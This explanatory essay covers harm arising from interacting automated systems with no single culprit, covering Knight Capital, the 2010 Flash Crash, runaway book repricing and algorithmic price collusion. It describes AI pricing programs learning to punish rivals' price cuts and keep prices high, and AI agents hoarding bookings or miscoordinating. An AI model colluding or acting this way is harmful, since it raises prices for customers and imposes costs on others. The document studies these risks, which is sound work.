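# Harm from interacting automated systems with no single culprit

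## What harm with no single culprit means

A driving program trained on American rules pulls over to the right to let an ambulance past, while one trained on Indian conventions pulls over to the left. Either would clear the way among cars that follow the same convention, but the two can block the ambulance if they share a road.

Neither program is faulty, and an engineer who examined each one separately would approve both. This kind of harm predates artificial intelligence (AI). Stock markets, power grids and cloud computing services have all suffered from automated systems that each worked roughly as intended. The problem now extends to AI because companies let language models carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these models increasingly interact with one another.

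### Terms and two tests

Here, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts without a human approving each act. A fixed rule such as "sell if the price drops 5%" counts, and so does a language model with access to tools. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the word about as broadly, for anything from a heating controller to a self-driving car. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for systems that adapt their decisions instead of following a set plan. The broad sense lets us learn from decades of older automation, but past interactions among fixed rules are only an analogy for what will happen among language models.

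System-level harm is damage that arises from how agents interact and would not arise if each ran alone. It often comes as a cascade, in which one event (the trigger) causes a small disturbance and a feedback loop (the amplifier) makes it large. For example, if many programs are set to sell when a price falls, one large sale can be the trigger. The amplifier is the loop in which selling lowers the price and the lower price causes more selling.

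Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour more strictly, as behaviour of the whole that nobody could deduce from the individual components. That seems too strict here, because anyone who had read both cars' driving rules could have predicted the blocked ambulance. But nobody checking one car had a reason to read the other's rules.

One test that helps show whether a harm lacks a single culprit is to run each agent alone, in otherwise ordinary conditions, and see whether the harm disappears. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field from the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws a similar boundary by excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

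This isolation test is too easy to pass, however. A program that forges payment instructions does no damage by itself, since a second program has to pay out, yet the forger is clearly the culprit. The replacement test instead asks whether another trigger would have caused the same harm if the agent that triggered it had been absent. Without the forger, the payments would have been in order, so the forger is to blame. But when a market or a grid is so strained that any of a hundred routine events could have made it fail, blaming the one that did explains very little.

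The replacement test is harder to apply because it concerns something that did not happen. Investigators can make some progress by checking how often disturbances of the same size had passed harmlessly before, and how close the system already was to its limits. The answer will often be a matter of degree. Somebody could still be answerable for harm that passes both tests, since people built the market or connected the machines, but that is a separate legal and moral question.

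The tests also distinguish this subject from the two dangers that most discussions of AI safety focus on. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call these misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with AI, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not want. Their remaining category, systemic risk, can arise without bad intentions or a badly behaved system. But it is much broader than system-level harm as defined here, because it includes mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

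### Knight Capital, a loss with a culprit

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital took on positions in about 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, described the mundane cause in its order settling the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

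Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had counted the shares already bought and stopped once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was full. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old Power Peg switch for another purpose, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

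When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated an old function, Power Peg, and kept sending child orders. The 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. An internal system had sent 97 emails pointing to the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them, the SEC (2013) noted when it announced a $12 million penalty.

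Knight's loss fails the isolation test, because the router would have kept buying and selling regardless of who was on the other side of the trades. The result of the replacement test depends on what is replaced. Any of the 212 orders could have set off the fault, so the orders were interchangeable, but nothing would have gone wrong without the misconfigured server. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. Since a second technician could have prevented the harm, it has a culprit, or at least an identifiable source.

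### Gain

How far a cascade grows depends on the size of the trigger and on the gain, meaning how much further disturbance each unit of disturbance causes. Suppose that someone sells one unit of a stock, and that the fall in price leads other programs to sell g units more. Those sales lead to g times g further units, and so on, for a total of

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying this sum by g gives the same sum without its first term. So the total minus g times the total equals 1, and for any g below 1 the total is 1/(1−g). The original unit grows to 2 at a gain of 0.5, to 10 at 0.9, and to 100 at 0.99. At a gain of 1 or above, the sum has no limit and the cascade sustains itself.

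This simple formula shows how a group of agents can be dangerous when no member is dangerous alone. If each agent responds to every unit of selling, whoever did it, by selling 0.09 units, one agent alone turns a shock of 1 into about 1.1, which nobody would notice. Ten together have a gain of 0.9 and turn the same shock into 10. An eleventh raises the gain to 0.99 and the total to 100, and with a twelfth the total grows without limit. It would be odd to blame the twelfth agent, because it runs the same rule as the other eleven and was only added last.

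In real systems, the gain changes as events unfold, agents that buy when others sell lower it, and every cascade ends eventually because something runs out. The example assumes that all the agents respond alike, which is most plausible when they share a model, a rule or an input and so fail together (a correlated failure). A gain that stays at 1 or above after the trigger has gone roughly describes what computer engineers call a metastable failure, an overload that keeps itself going.

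Gain determines how large a cascade gets but not how fast it grows. At a gain of 0.99, a shock takes 68 rounds of reaction to reach half its final size. The people in charge have almost three days to notice and step in if each round takes an hour, but only about seven-tenths of a second if each takes ten milliseconds.

### Perrow and his critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow made this shortage of time one half of a general theory of accidents, which he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published in 1984. In a later edition of the book, *Normal accidents* (1999), the theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody designed or that the operators have forgotten, so for a while nobody understands what is happening. Tight coupling means that processes run fast and cannot wait,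 the steps must come in a fixed order, and there is little slack. Any substitute or buffer must be designed in, because there is no time to improvise one.

One of Perrow's examples is an accident on an oil tanker, where the cargo and the engine were never meant to interact. The tanker grazed a submerged wreck on the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where a tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil.

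Perrow calls accidents like this "normal" because such a system will eventually have one. He did not mean that they are frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) later reserved the label for cases where everyone tries hard to play safe and fails anyway, which excludes some famous disasters. Fukushima did not qualify, because the plant's owner admitted having ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Knight would not qualify either, because of its 97 unread emails. The restriction is useful because a complicated system is a convenient excuse for managers who did not listen.

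The best-known reply came from researchers such as Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control looked complex and tightly coupled, yet they had few accidents. The researchers credited the staff's technical expertise, their preoccupation with failure, and their readiness to let whoever knew most make the decision. On this view, good organisation can prevent the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

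*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both camps. Perrow classified whole industries by complexity and coupling, but his classification predicts accident rates poorly. Commercial aviation is very safe although he classed it as high-risk, and mining has a long record of deaths although he ranked it low. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred the coupling of some industries from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular. Air traffic control does not refute him, however, because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

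The engineers seem to have the stronger argument. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks, since a theory that predicts only rare accidents is consistent with the fact that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by mistake. But their main point holds. Coupling and complexity are properties of particular designs, and designers can often reduce them, usually by giving up some efficiency. Perrow himself proposed a similar remedy, which was to build systems from modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others.

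Perrow's accidents begin with something breaking. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that correctly working parts can also interact unsafely, as the two cars did with the ambulance. This further correction matters even more for interacting software.

### How groups of AI agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of AI groups by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

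Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. They tested their ambulance example with two versions of the language model GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This was a small laboratory test on models that are now old, but in it, training each model on its own country's rules made the pair fail far more often.

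Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but are not completely opposed. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome that could be improved for at least one agent without hurting the others. It need not involve hostility. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for the user if only one assistant does it, but diners are much worse off if every assistant does.

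Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high at the customers' expense.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse as models improve, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing the goal that causes the problem.

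The three types do not cover every case. When Hammond and colleagues classify their own case studies, they put the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, under none of them. They list it instead under two "risk factors", network effects and destabilising dynamics (which include feedback loops). A cascade depends on how strongly and quickly each agent reacts to the others, so the agents' goals are a poor guide to it, and gain and coupling describe it better.

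This kind of harm may arise even when a single company runs all the agents and has tested each one thoroughly. Reid and colleagues, at the Gradient Institute in Australia, start from the premise that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. They consider only the case of a single organisation that controls every agent it runs, such as one agent that handles new hires, another that sets up their computer accounts and a third that arranges their pay. Even there, they expect agents to pass on one another's errors, misread messages, and agree with each other when they should be checking each other's work.

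The premise is surely right as a matter of logic, and the example of the twelve identical sellers is enough to prove it. Only real cases can show how often it matters in practice.

Six cases follow. Each has an official or first-hand account, and each involved several interacting automated systems. The second condition rules out Knight Capital. Four cases mainly involve older automation and apply to language-model agents by analogy: the Flash Crash, pricing programs that raise prices without an agreement, the Iberian blackout of April 2025 and the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025. The other two date from 2026 and involve language-model agents directly. One is a set of experiments with groups of Anthropic's Claude agents, and the other is an intrusion by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The selection leans towards large failures because those get long investigations.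 It can show how such harm happens, but not how common it is.

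## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6% in less than five minutes and regained nearly all of the loss in the next 15 minutes. No news explained the fall or the recovery. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion of market value.

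The crash started in futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Investors who own shares often sell futures to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. The contract at the centre of the crash, the E-mini, tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. In May 2010 one contract was worth a little over $50,000.

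Market makers are traders who stand ready to both buy and sell, and who earn the small difference between the two prices. The order book lists all unfilled offers to buy and sell, and its depth is the number of contracts those offers cover. When depth is low, even a modest sale uses up the best offers to buy, and the price drops to the next ones.

### The afternoon by the clock

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated the crash together. Most accounts rely on the chronology in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The two agencies released the report's main findings on 30 September 2010. All times are Eastern.

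By 2:00 p.m. the Dow was already down 161 points, or about 1.5%. Investors were worried about Greece's finances, the British election and an upcoming US jobs report, according to the SEC.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but Reuters used the exchange's internal documents to identify it as Waddell & Reed, in a story that ran in Stabroek News as *Single U.S. trade helped spark May's flash crash* (2010). Fortune (2010) reported that the company had already described its trades that day as "part of the normal operation" of its funds.

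Waddell & Reed automated the selling. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' description of the program, which was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The 9% rate was meant as a precaution, since a seller who accounts for a small share of trading should not move the market much.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has different prices in two places, also bought E-minis while selling either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 and itself trades like a share. Their trades kept the prices of the futures and the shares close together, and so carried the selling from the futures market into the stock market.

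By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The price had slid at first, then lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes from about 2:42. By 2:45:28 buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day, and an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

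### How volume fed the selling

The weak point was the 9% rule, which relied on the assumption that a busy market can absorb more selling. That is usually true, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and in that case it does not indicate how many people want to keep them.

As an invented example, suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900, and long-term investors will buy up to 1,000 a minute at about the current price. The investors can buy everything the program sells. Then the fast traders start passing contracts among themselves, because each of them wants to hold as few as possible. Volume doubles to 20,000, and the program sells 1,800 in the next minute. The investors still want only 1,000, so the fast traders buy the other 800 and try to resell them, which adds to the volume again. Even if the program speeds up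 no further, fast traders who can hold 6,000 contracts between them will reach that limit after seven and a half minutes. The price must then fall until new buyers come in.

The gain of this loop depends on how often each contract changes hands. If each contract the program sells trades k times within the minute, counting the program's own sale, it adds k to the volume and 0.09 × k to the program's sales in the next minute. If the first buyer keeps the contract, k is 1 and the gain is a harmless 0.09. If k is 5, the gain is 0.45. At 11 it is 0.99, and at 12 it passes 1, so the program would sell faster and faster until it had nothing left to sell. Because k depends on how other traders behave and not on the program's rule, the rule's author could not have found the danger by testing the program alone.

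Judging by the real figures, the market seems to have been extremely busy. To sell 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes at 9% of volume, the program would have needed total volume of about 30,000 contracts a minute. The average over the three preceding days was about 6,000. These figures don't show how much of the trading was the same contracts being bought and resold. They also don't show how closely the program followed its rule, which later became part of the dispute.

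### Shares at one cent

Trouble in the futures market became a second crisis in individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. A share of Apple sold for almost $100,000. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50.

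Many of the sales came from stop-loss orders, which ordinary investors leave with their brokers as protection. These orders sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and each sale could push the price low enough to trigger the next order.

With so few buyers left, the sales went through at whatever offers remained. Some of these were "stub quotes", prices such as one cent that dealers posted only because they had to quote something, and that they never expected anyone to accept.

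Accenture's share price reached one cent more than three minutes after trading in the E-mini had resumed, when the futures price was already recovering. The five-second pause covered only the futures market and could not affect orders that the earlier fall had already triggered elsewhere.

### What the fast traders did

Many people suspected high-frequency traders of causing the crash. In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of American retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the turmoil. Kirilenko and colleagues cited the survey in slides on an early version of *The Flash Crash* and said that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

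They had unusually good data. The CFTC gave them a record of every completed E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides and which side had accepted the other's standing offer. More than 15,000 accounts traded on the day of the crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues first identified the intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day but ended up holding little. An intermediary had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash, finish those days with a position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and stay close to that position from minute to minute. They called the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, fewer than 200 on a typical day, "Market Makers". They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on 3 to 5 May, so what a trader did in the crash could not affect its category.

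The intermediaries had very little capacity to absorb the fund's sales. Their combined holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Traders who could carry larger positions, probably because they were selling shares at the same time, bought most of the difference.

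The researchers then compared how each group's holdings moved with the price second by second. For the 16 fast traders, the relationship during the fall was much the same as on the three ordinary days, but for the slower market makers it changed.

This is weaker evidence of the fast traders' innocence than it sounds. The fall lasted only 13 minutes, and the estimates are so imprecise that the fast traders' immediate response to price moves could have changed by 40% without the test detecting it. The data also cover only completed trades, so they would not show a trader cancelling all its offers to buy, and vanishing offers were a large part of what went wrong. The study does not independently confirm the official account either, because several of its authors had worked for the CFTC and the regulators drew on an early version of the study.

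Even if the finding is right, unchanged behaviour can do harm when conditions change. On the ordinary days, the fast traders made about 34% of all sales in which the seller accepted a standing offer to buy, but about 55% of the last such sales before the price dropped. They were good at selling to the last buyers at a given price. That matters little when new buyers arrive moments later. But on 6 May, shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts in this way as the price continued to fall sharply, roughly twice as many as the remaining offers to buy could absorb by 2:45:28.

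### The dispute over blame

The regulators found that the fund's program played the leading role in the crash, and the press went further. One headline quoted by aiCIO, a trade magazine for investment officers, read "Lone $4.1 Billion Sale Led to 'Flash Crash' in May". By then Waddell & Reed's share price had dropped more than 20%.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, read the same findings differently. In *Crash Cart*, a statement of 1 October, Chilton (2010) wrote, "There was no one culprit", and also pointed to the bad news from Europe, the disappearing buyers and the links between markets. About two weeks later, Chilton told aiCIO that the sale was "just one domino", though the first to fall. The two remarks are consistent, because the sale could have come first without deserving most of the blame.

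The selling program passes the isolation test fairly easily. On a calm day with plenty of buyers and nobody recirculating the contracts, its gain would have been close to 0.09. The sale might still have lowered the price somewhat, but Accenture shares would not have fallen to one cent.

The replacement test is harder. The program seems to have mattered more than Aldrich and colleagues allow when they suggest that any of millions of actions that day could have set off the crash. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the program alone sold about 35,000. Without the program, the gap would have closed if everyone else had made the same trades, though they would not have, since many were reacting to the falling price. Still, the sale changed the fund's position by more than any trader's had changed in a single day that year, so it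 was hardly a routine event. Aldrich and colleagues also conclude that the sale and the unsettled market were together enough to explain the crash.

They also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when markets were similarly strained and the exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed much the same path that afternoon, but without the sudden plunge. A single comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that even a strained, busy market needed a substantial shock to crash.

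The fund's decision to sell so much so quickly was therefore partly responsible for the crash. But its program followed its rule, whereas Knight Capital's failure involved a server that was missing an update. The fragility that turned a large sale into a crash came from other traders.

#### Nanex and the resellers

The most persistent critic of the official account was Nanex, a firm that sells market data. Waddell & Reed, hoping to clear its name, gave Nanex its trading records. According to aiCIO, Nanex found the program "very well behaved" because it traded in a way meant to avoid moving the market, stopped when prices fell sharply, and did most of its selling after the low. Nanex blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and then sold them as fast as they could, 2,000 or more at a time.

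The point about timing is correct but proves little. According to the regulators' figures, 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45 p.m., but the 35,000 already sold were nearly six times what the intermediaries could hold.

Nanex also argued that the fund only posted its own offers and never accepted other traders' standing offers. But the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. In a 2013 working paper that also used the fund's data, Menkveld found evidence that partly supports Nanex's account. The fund timed some trades to take advantage of brief price rises rather than following its volume target blindly. Trading volume therefore probably determined the fund's selling less strictly than in the simple version of the loop, with its fixed 9%.

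Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013) reprinted Menkveld's conclusion that the fund's trades did not directly cause the steep falls. About 300 milliseconds after those trades, others sold heavily, and the price dropped sharply at the same time. Menkveld wrote that, on one reading, the crash "really is the product of agent interaction".

That seems a better description than Nanex's. The resellers pass the isolation test, because they would have had almost nothing to sell if others hadn't sold to them first. Individually, they probably pass the replacement test too. If any one of the 16 fast traders had been absent, the others would have been just as quick to sell their contracts. It is much less clear that the crash would have happened if all 16 had been absent.

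#### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* focuses on the connections between markets rather than the traders. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY until the prices match. This lets someone selling E-minis in Chicago reach buyers on every American stock exchange. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this connection failed at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and did not recover until about 2:53. During that time, the fund could sell only to whoever was still buying E-minis.

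This harmed the fund, which was also suspected of causing the crash. Yueshen estimated in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the fund overpaid by $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6% of the value of what it set out to sell.

Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that the connection failed because arbitrageurs hit their risk limits. As the price kept falling, these traders bought more and more E-minis and sold more and more shares, with no chance to unwind. Every trading firm caps such positions and must stop when it reaches the cap. A broken cable is an unlikely explanation, because Aldrich and colleagues found that until the pause, orders for SPY in New Jersey still responded to price changes in Chicago within about eight milliseconds.

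If they are right, this is the clearest case of harm without a culprit in the episode. A single arbitrageur that stops at its limit is behaving prudently and does no damage, and another firm in its place would stop too. The damage comes from a correlated failure, in which many firms reach similar limits within the same few minutes.

But the evidence is thin, and Menkveld and Yueshen themselves call it "suggestive". The steep fall began at about 2:42, more than two minutes before the prices of the E-mini and SPY stopped moving together, so the break can explain why the fall got worse but not why it started. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible amplifier in the public record of trades, where SPY prices were reported with a growing delay that eventually reached 90 seconds. The delay began at about the same time as the crash, and they could not tell whether stale prices had frightened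 traders away or the rush of trading had merely slowed the reporting.

#### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao on American charges of fraud and manipulation. Sarao was a 37-year-old trader from Hounslow in west London who worked from his parents' home. The US Justice Department said that he had helped to spark the crash, according to Fortune's *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 'flash crash'* (2015).

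Sarao's offence was spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders about supply or demand, intending to cancel them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes the main method. A program placed a block of typically five large sell orders a little above the current price. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders too, usually in under half a second, so that nobody could accept them. The orders made it look as though heavy selling was coming, which pushed the price down and let Sarao buy at the lower price.

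On 6 May 2010 Sarao switched this program on about 14 times. While it ran, its orders made up over 20% of the sell side of the order book on average.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. Fortune's *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that the charges included contributing to the crash. Sarao admitted to spoofing on 6 May as part of a scheme that lasted more than five years, but not to causing the crash. The separate spoofing count concerned a single morning in March 2014.

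The government's experts argued that large imbalances in the order book, like those Sarao created, have a significant effect on prices. Aldrich and colleagues tested this using data from 34 trading days. They estimated that adding a typical Sarao block of 2,400 contracts in sell orders at the usual distance from the current price would lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash.

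An average over mostly ordinary days could understate the effect in a market that was already failing. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs may have been monitoring the market for such imbalances, and that the imbalances may have led other traders to leave. They still consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash.

The isolation test is of little use here because fake orders, like the forged payment instructions, do nothing unless somebody reacts to them. The replacement test is much more informative because Sarao's own record supplies the comparison. He used the program about 3,650 times over the years, including on the two days before the crash, when the market did not collapse. Sarao was responsible for at least $12.9 million in unlawful gains, but the crash would probably have happened without his trading that afternoon.

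## Pricing programs that raise prices without an agreement

In April 2011, a bookseller on Amazon listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, for $23,698,655.93. The only other new copy was also listed for millions of dollars, although used copies had started at $35.54 a few weeks earlier.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen worked out the cause by watching the listing as the prices rose. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath evidently wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a markup.

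Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a price of $100 grows to about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $11,600 after 20, $18.5 million after 51 and $23.4 million after 52. At one round a day, 52 rounds take less than two months. Eisen's figures fit the two rules closely. When Eisen first looked, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91. Applying the rules repeatedly to that price shows that bordeebook would soon ask $3,536,674. By the end of the next day, it was asking $3,536,675.57.

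Either rule is harmless against a rival with a fixed price, since one stays just below that price and the other stays 27% above it. When the two rules respond to each other, every round of repricing raises both prices, and neither program had an upper limit. Somebody eventually noticed, and on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed, to $134.97.

The spiral that raised the price of a book about flies to $23 million did little damage, because nobody had to buy the book at that price. A price that stays a few percent too high for years is much worse for customers and much harder to notice.

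### Why a high price can last

Tacit collusion means that sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Economists often study it with a Bertrand game, in which sellers set their prices at the same time in each round and customers then choose. If the products are identical, everyone buys the cheapest, so the sellers undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost. If the products differ a little, some customers will pay extra for their favourite, so the sellers stop undercutting one another at a somewhat higher price. At that price, no seller could earn more by changing only its own price (a Nash equilibrium).

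Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a version with two sellers in which each unit costs 1 to supply. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

e^((2−p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. The competitive price works out at about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92.

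With 100 customers, each seller earns about 22 per round if both charge 1.47, and about 34 if both charge 1.92. If one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, it earns 41 and its rival earns 20, so the cut raises its profit by 7 in that round. But if the rival responds by returning to 1.47 in later rounds, both go back to earning about 22, over 11 less per round than when both charged 1.92. Sellers who expect this retaliation have a reason to keep prices high, even if they never communicate.

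### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing programs would learn on their own to raise prices without an agreement. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning through trial and error which actions bring the best results.

Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from in each, a table of 3,375 entries. An entry estimates how much the program will earn in the long run if it charges a particular price in a particular situation. After each round, the program updates the single entry it has just tried. In the researchers' main example, the rule was

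new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

The last term lets a program learn to avoid price cuts that provoke retaliation. If a cut keeps leading to situations with poor profits, the low estimates for those situations gradually lower the estimate for the cut.

The programs began by choosing prices at random and shifted slowly towards the prices with the highest estimates. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

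Prices nearly always settled above the competitive level, but rarely as high as a monopolist's. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, profits reached 85% with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs whose prices had settled and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, the other program then dropped its price to about 1.54, largely regardless of the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the program that made it 3 to 4% of its long-run profit. After a small cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. That looks like punishment, because a system drifting back to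 its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that these programs learn far too slowly. At one mid-range setting, they took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. With a round every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and the firm would charge partly random prices for much of that time. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) also notes, citing earlier research, that competitors can easily exploit such programs.

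Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train their programs in simulations first. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level. Training in advance therefore speeds up collusion in a new market, but the programs still have to relearn it there.

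The simulated market was also very simple. The programs still colluded when costs differed, demand changed randomly or they had more prices to choose from, but the researchers mostly tested these complications one at a time. When a firm entered and left the market at random, the measure fell below 60%, and punishments became so mild that cutting the price was often profitable. The competing programs were all of the same type, which may make coordination easier.

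Another objection is that the programs may have charged high prices because they learned badly. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory of past actions. Without memory, a program can't punish a rival for what it did earlier, so the high prices looked more like a mistake than a strategy. A firm would presumably replace a program that kept missing profitable price cuts.

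This objection does not hold for the later experiment. In about half of the sessions in the main example, each program responded as well as possible to the other, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of their potential profit. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, prices fell close to the competitive level. The objection about speed is more serious, and simulations of slow learners could not settle it.

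Prices can also rise without punishment of this kind. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) modelled firms that choose simple rules for responding to rivals' prices, and found that such rules can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. For example, if a shop automatically matches every price cut, its rival gains few customers by cutting first. Economists disagree over whether to call such outcomes collusion.

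### German petrol stations

The best evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations, which must report their prices publicly. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) measured what happened to the stations' margins (the price of fuel minus its cost to the station).

The stations did not announce when they installed software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks. About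 20% of stations met the test, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might install software just when its business is changing for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. This method works only if a brand's decision affects a station's margins through the software alone, which would not be true if the brand changed its whole pricing policy at the same time.

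Adopting the pricing software raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations with no rivals should have profited too.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the pricing software. Margins were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it. An earlier working paper by Assad gave 9% for the overall effect and 28% for two-station markets where both adopted, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

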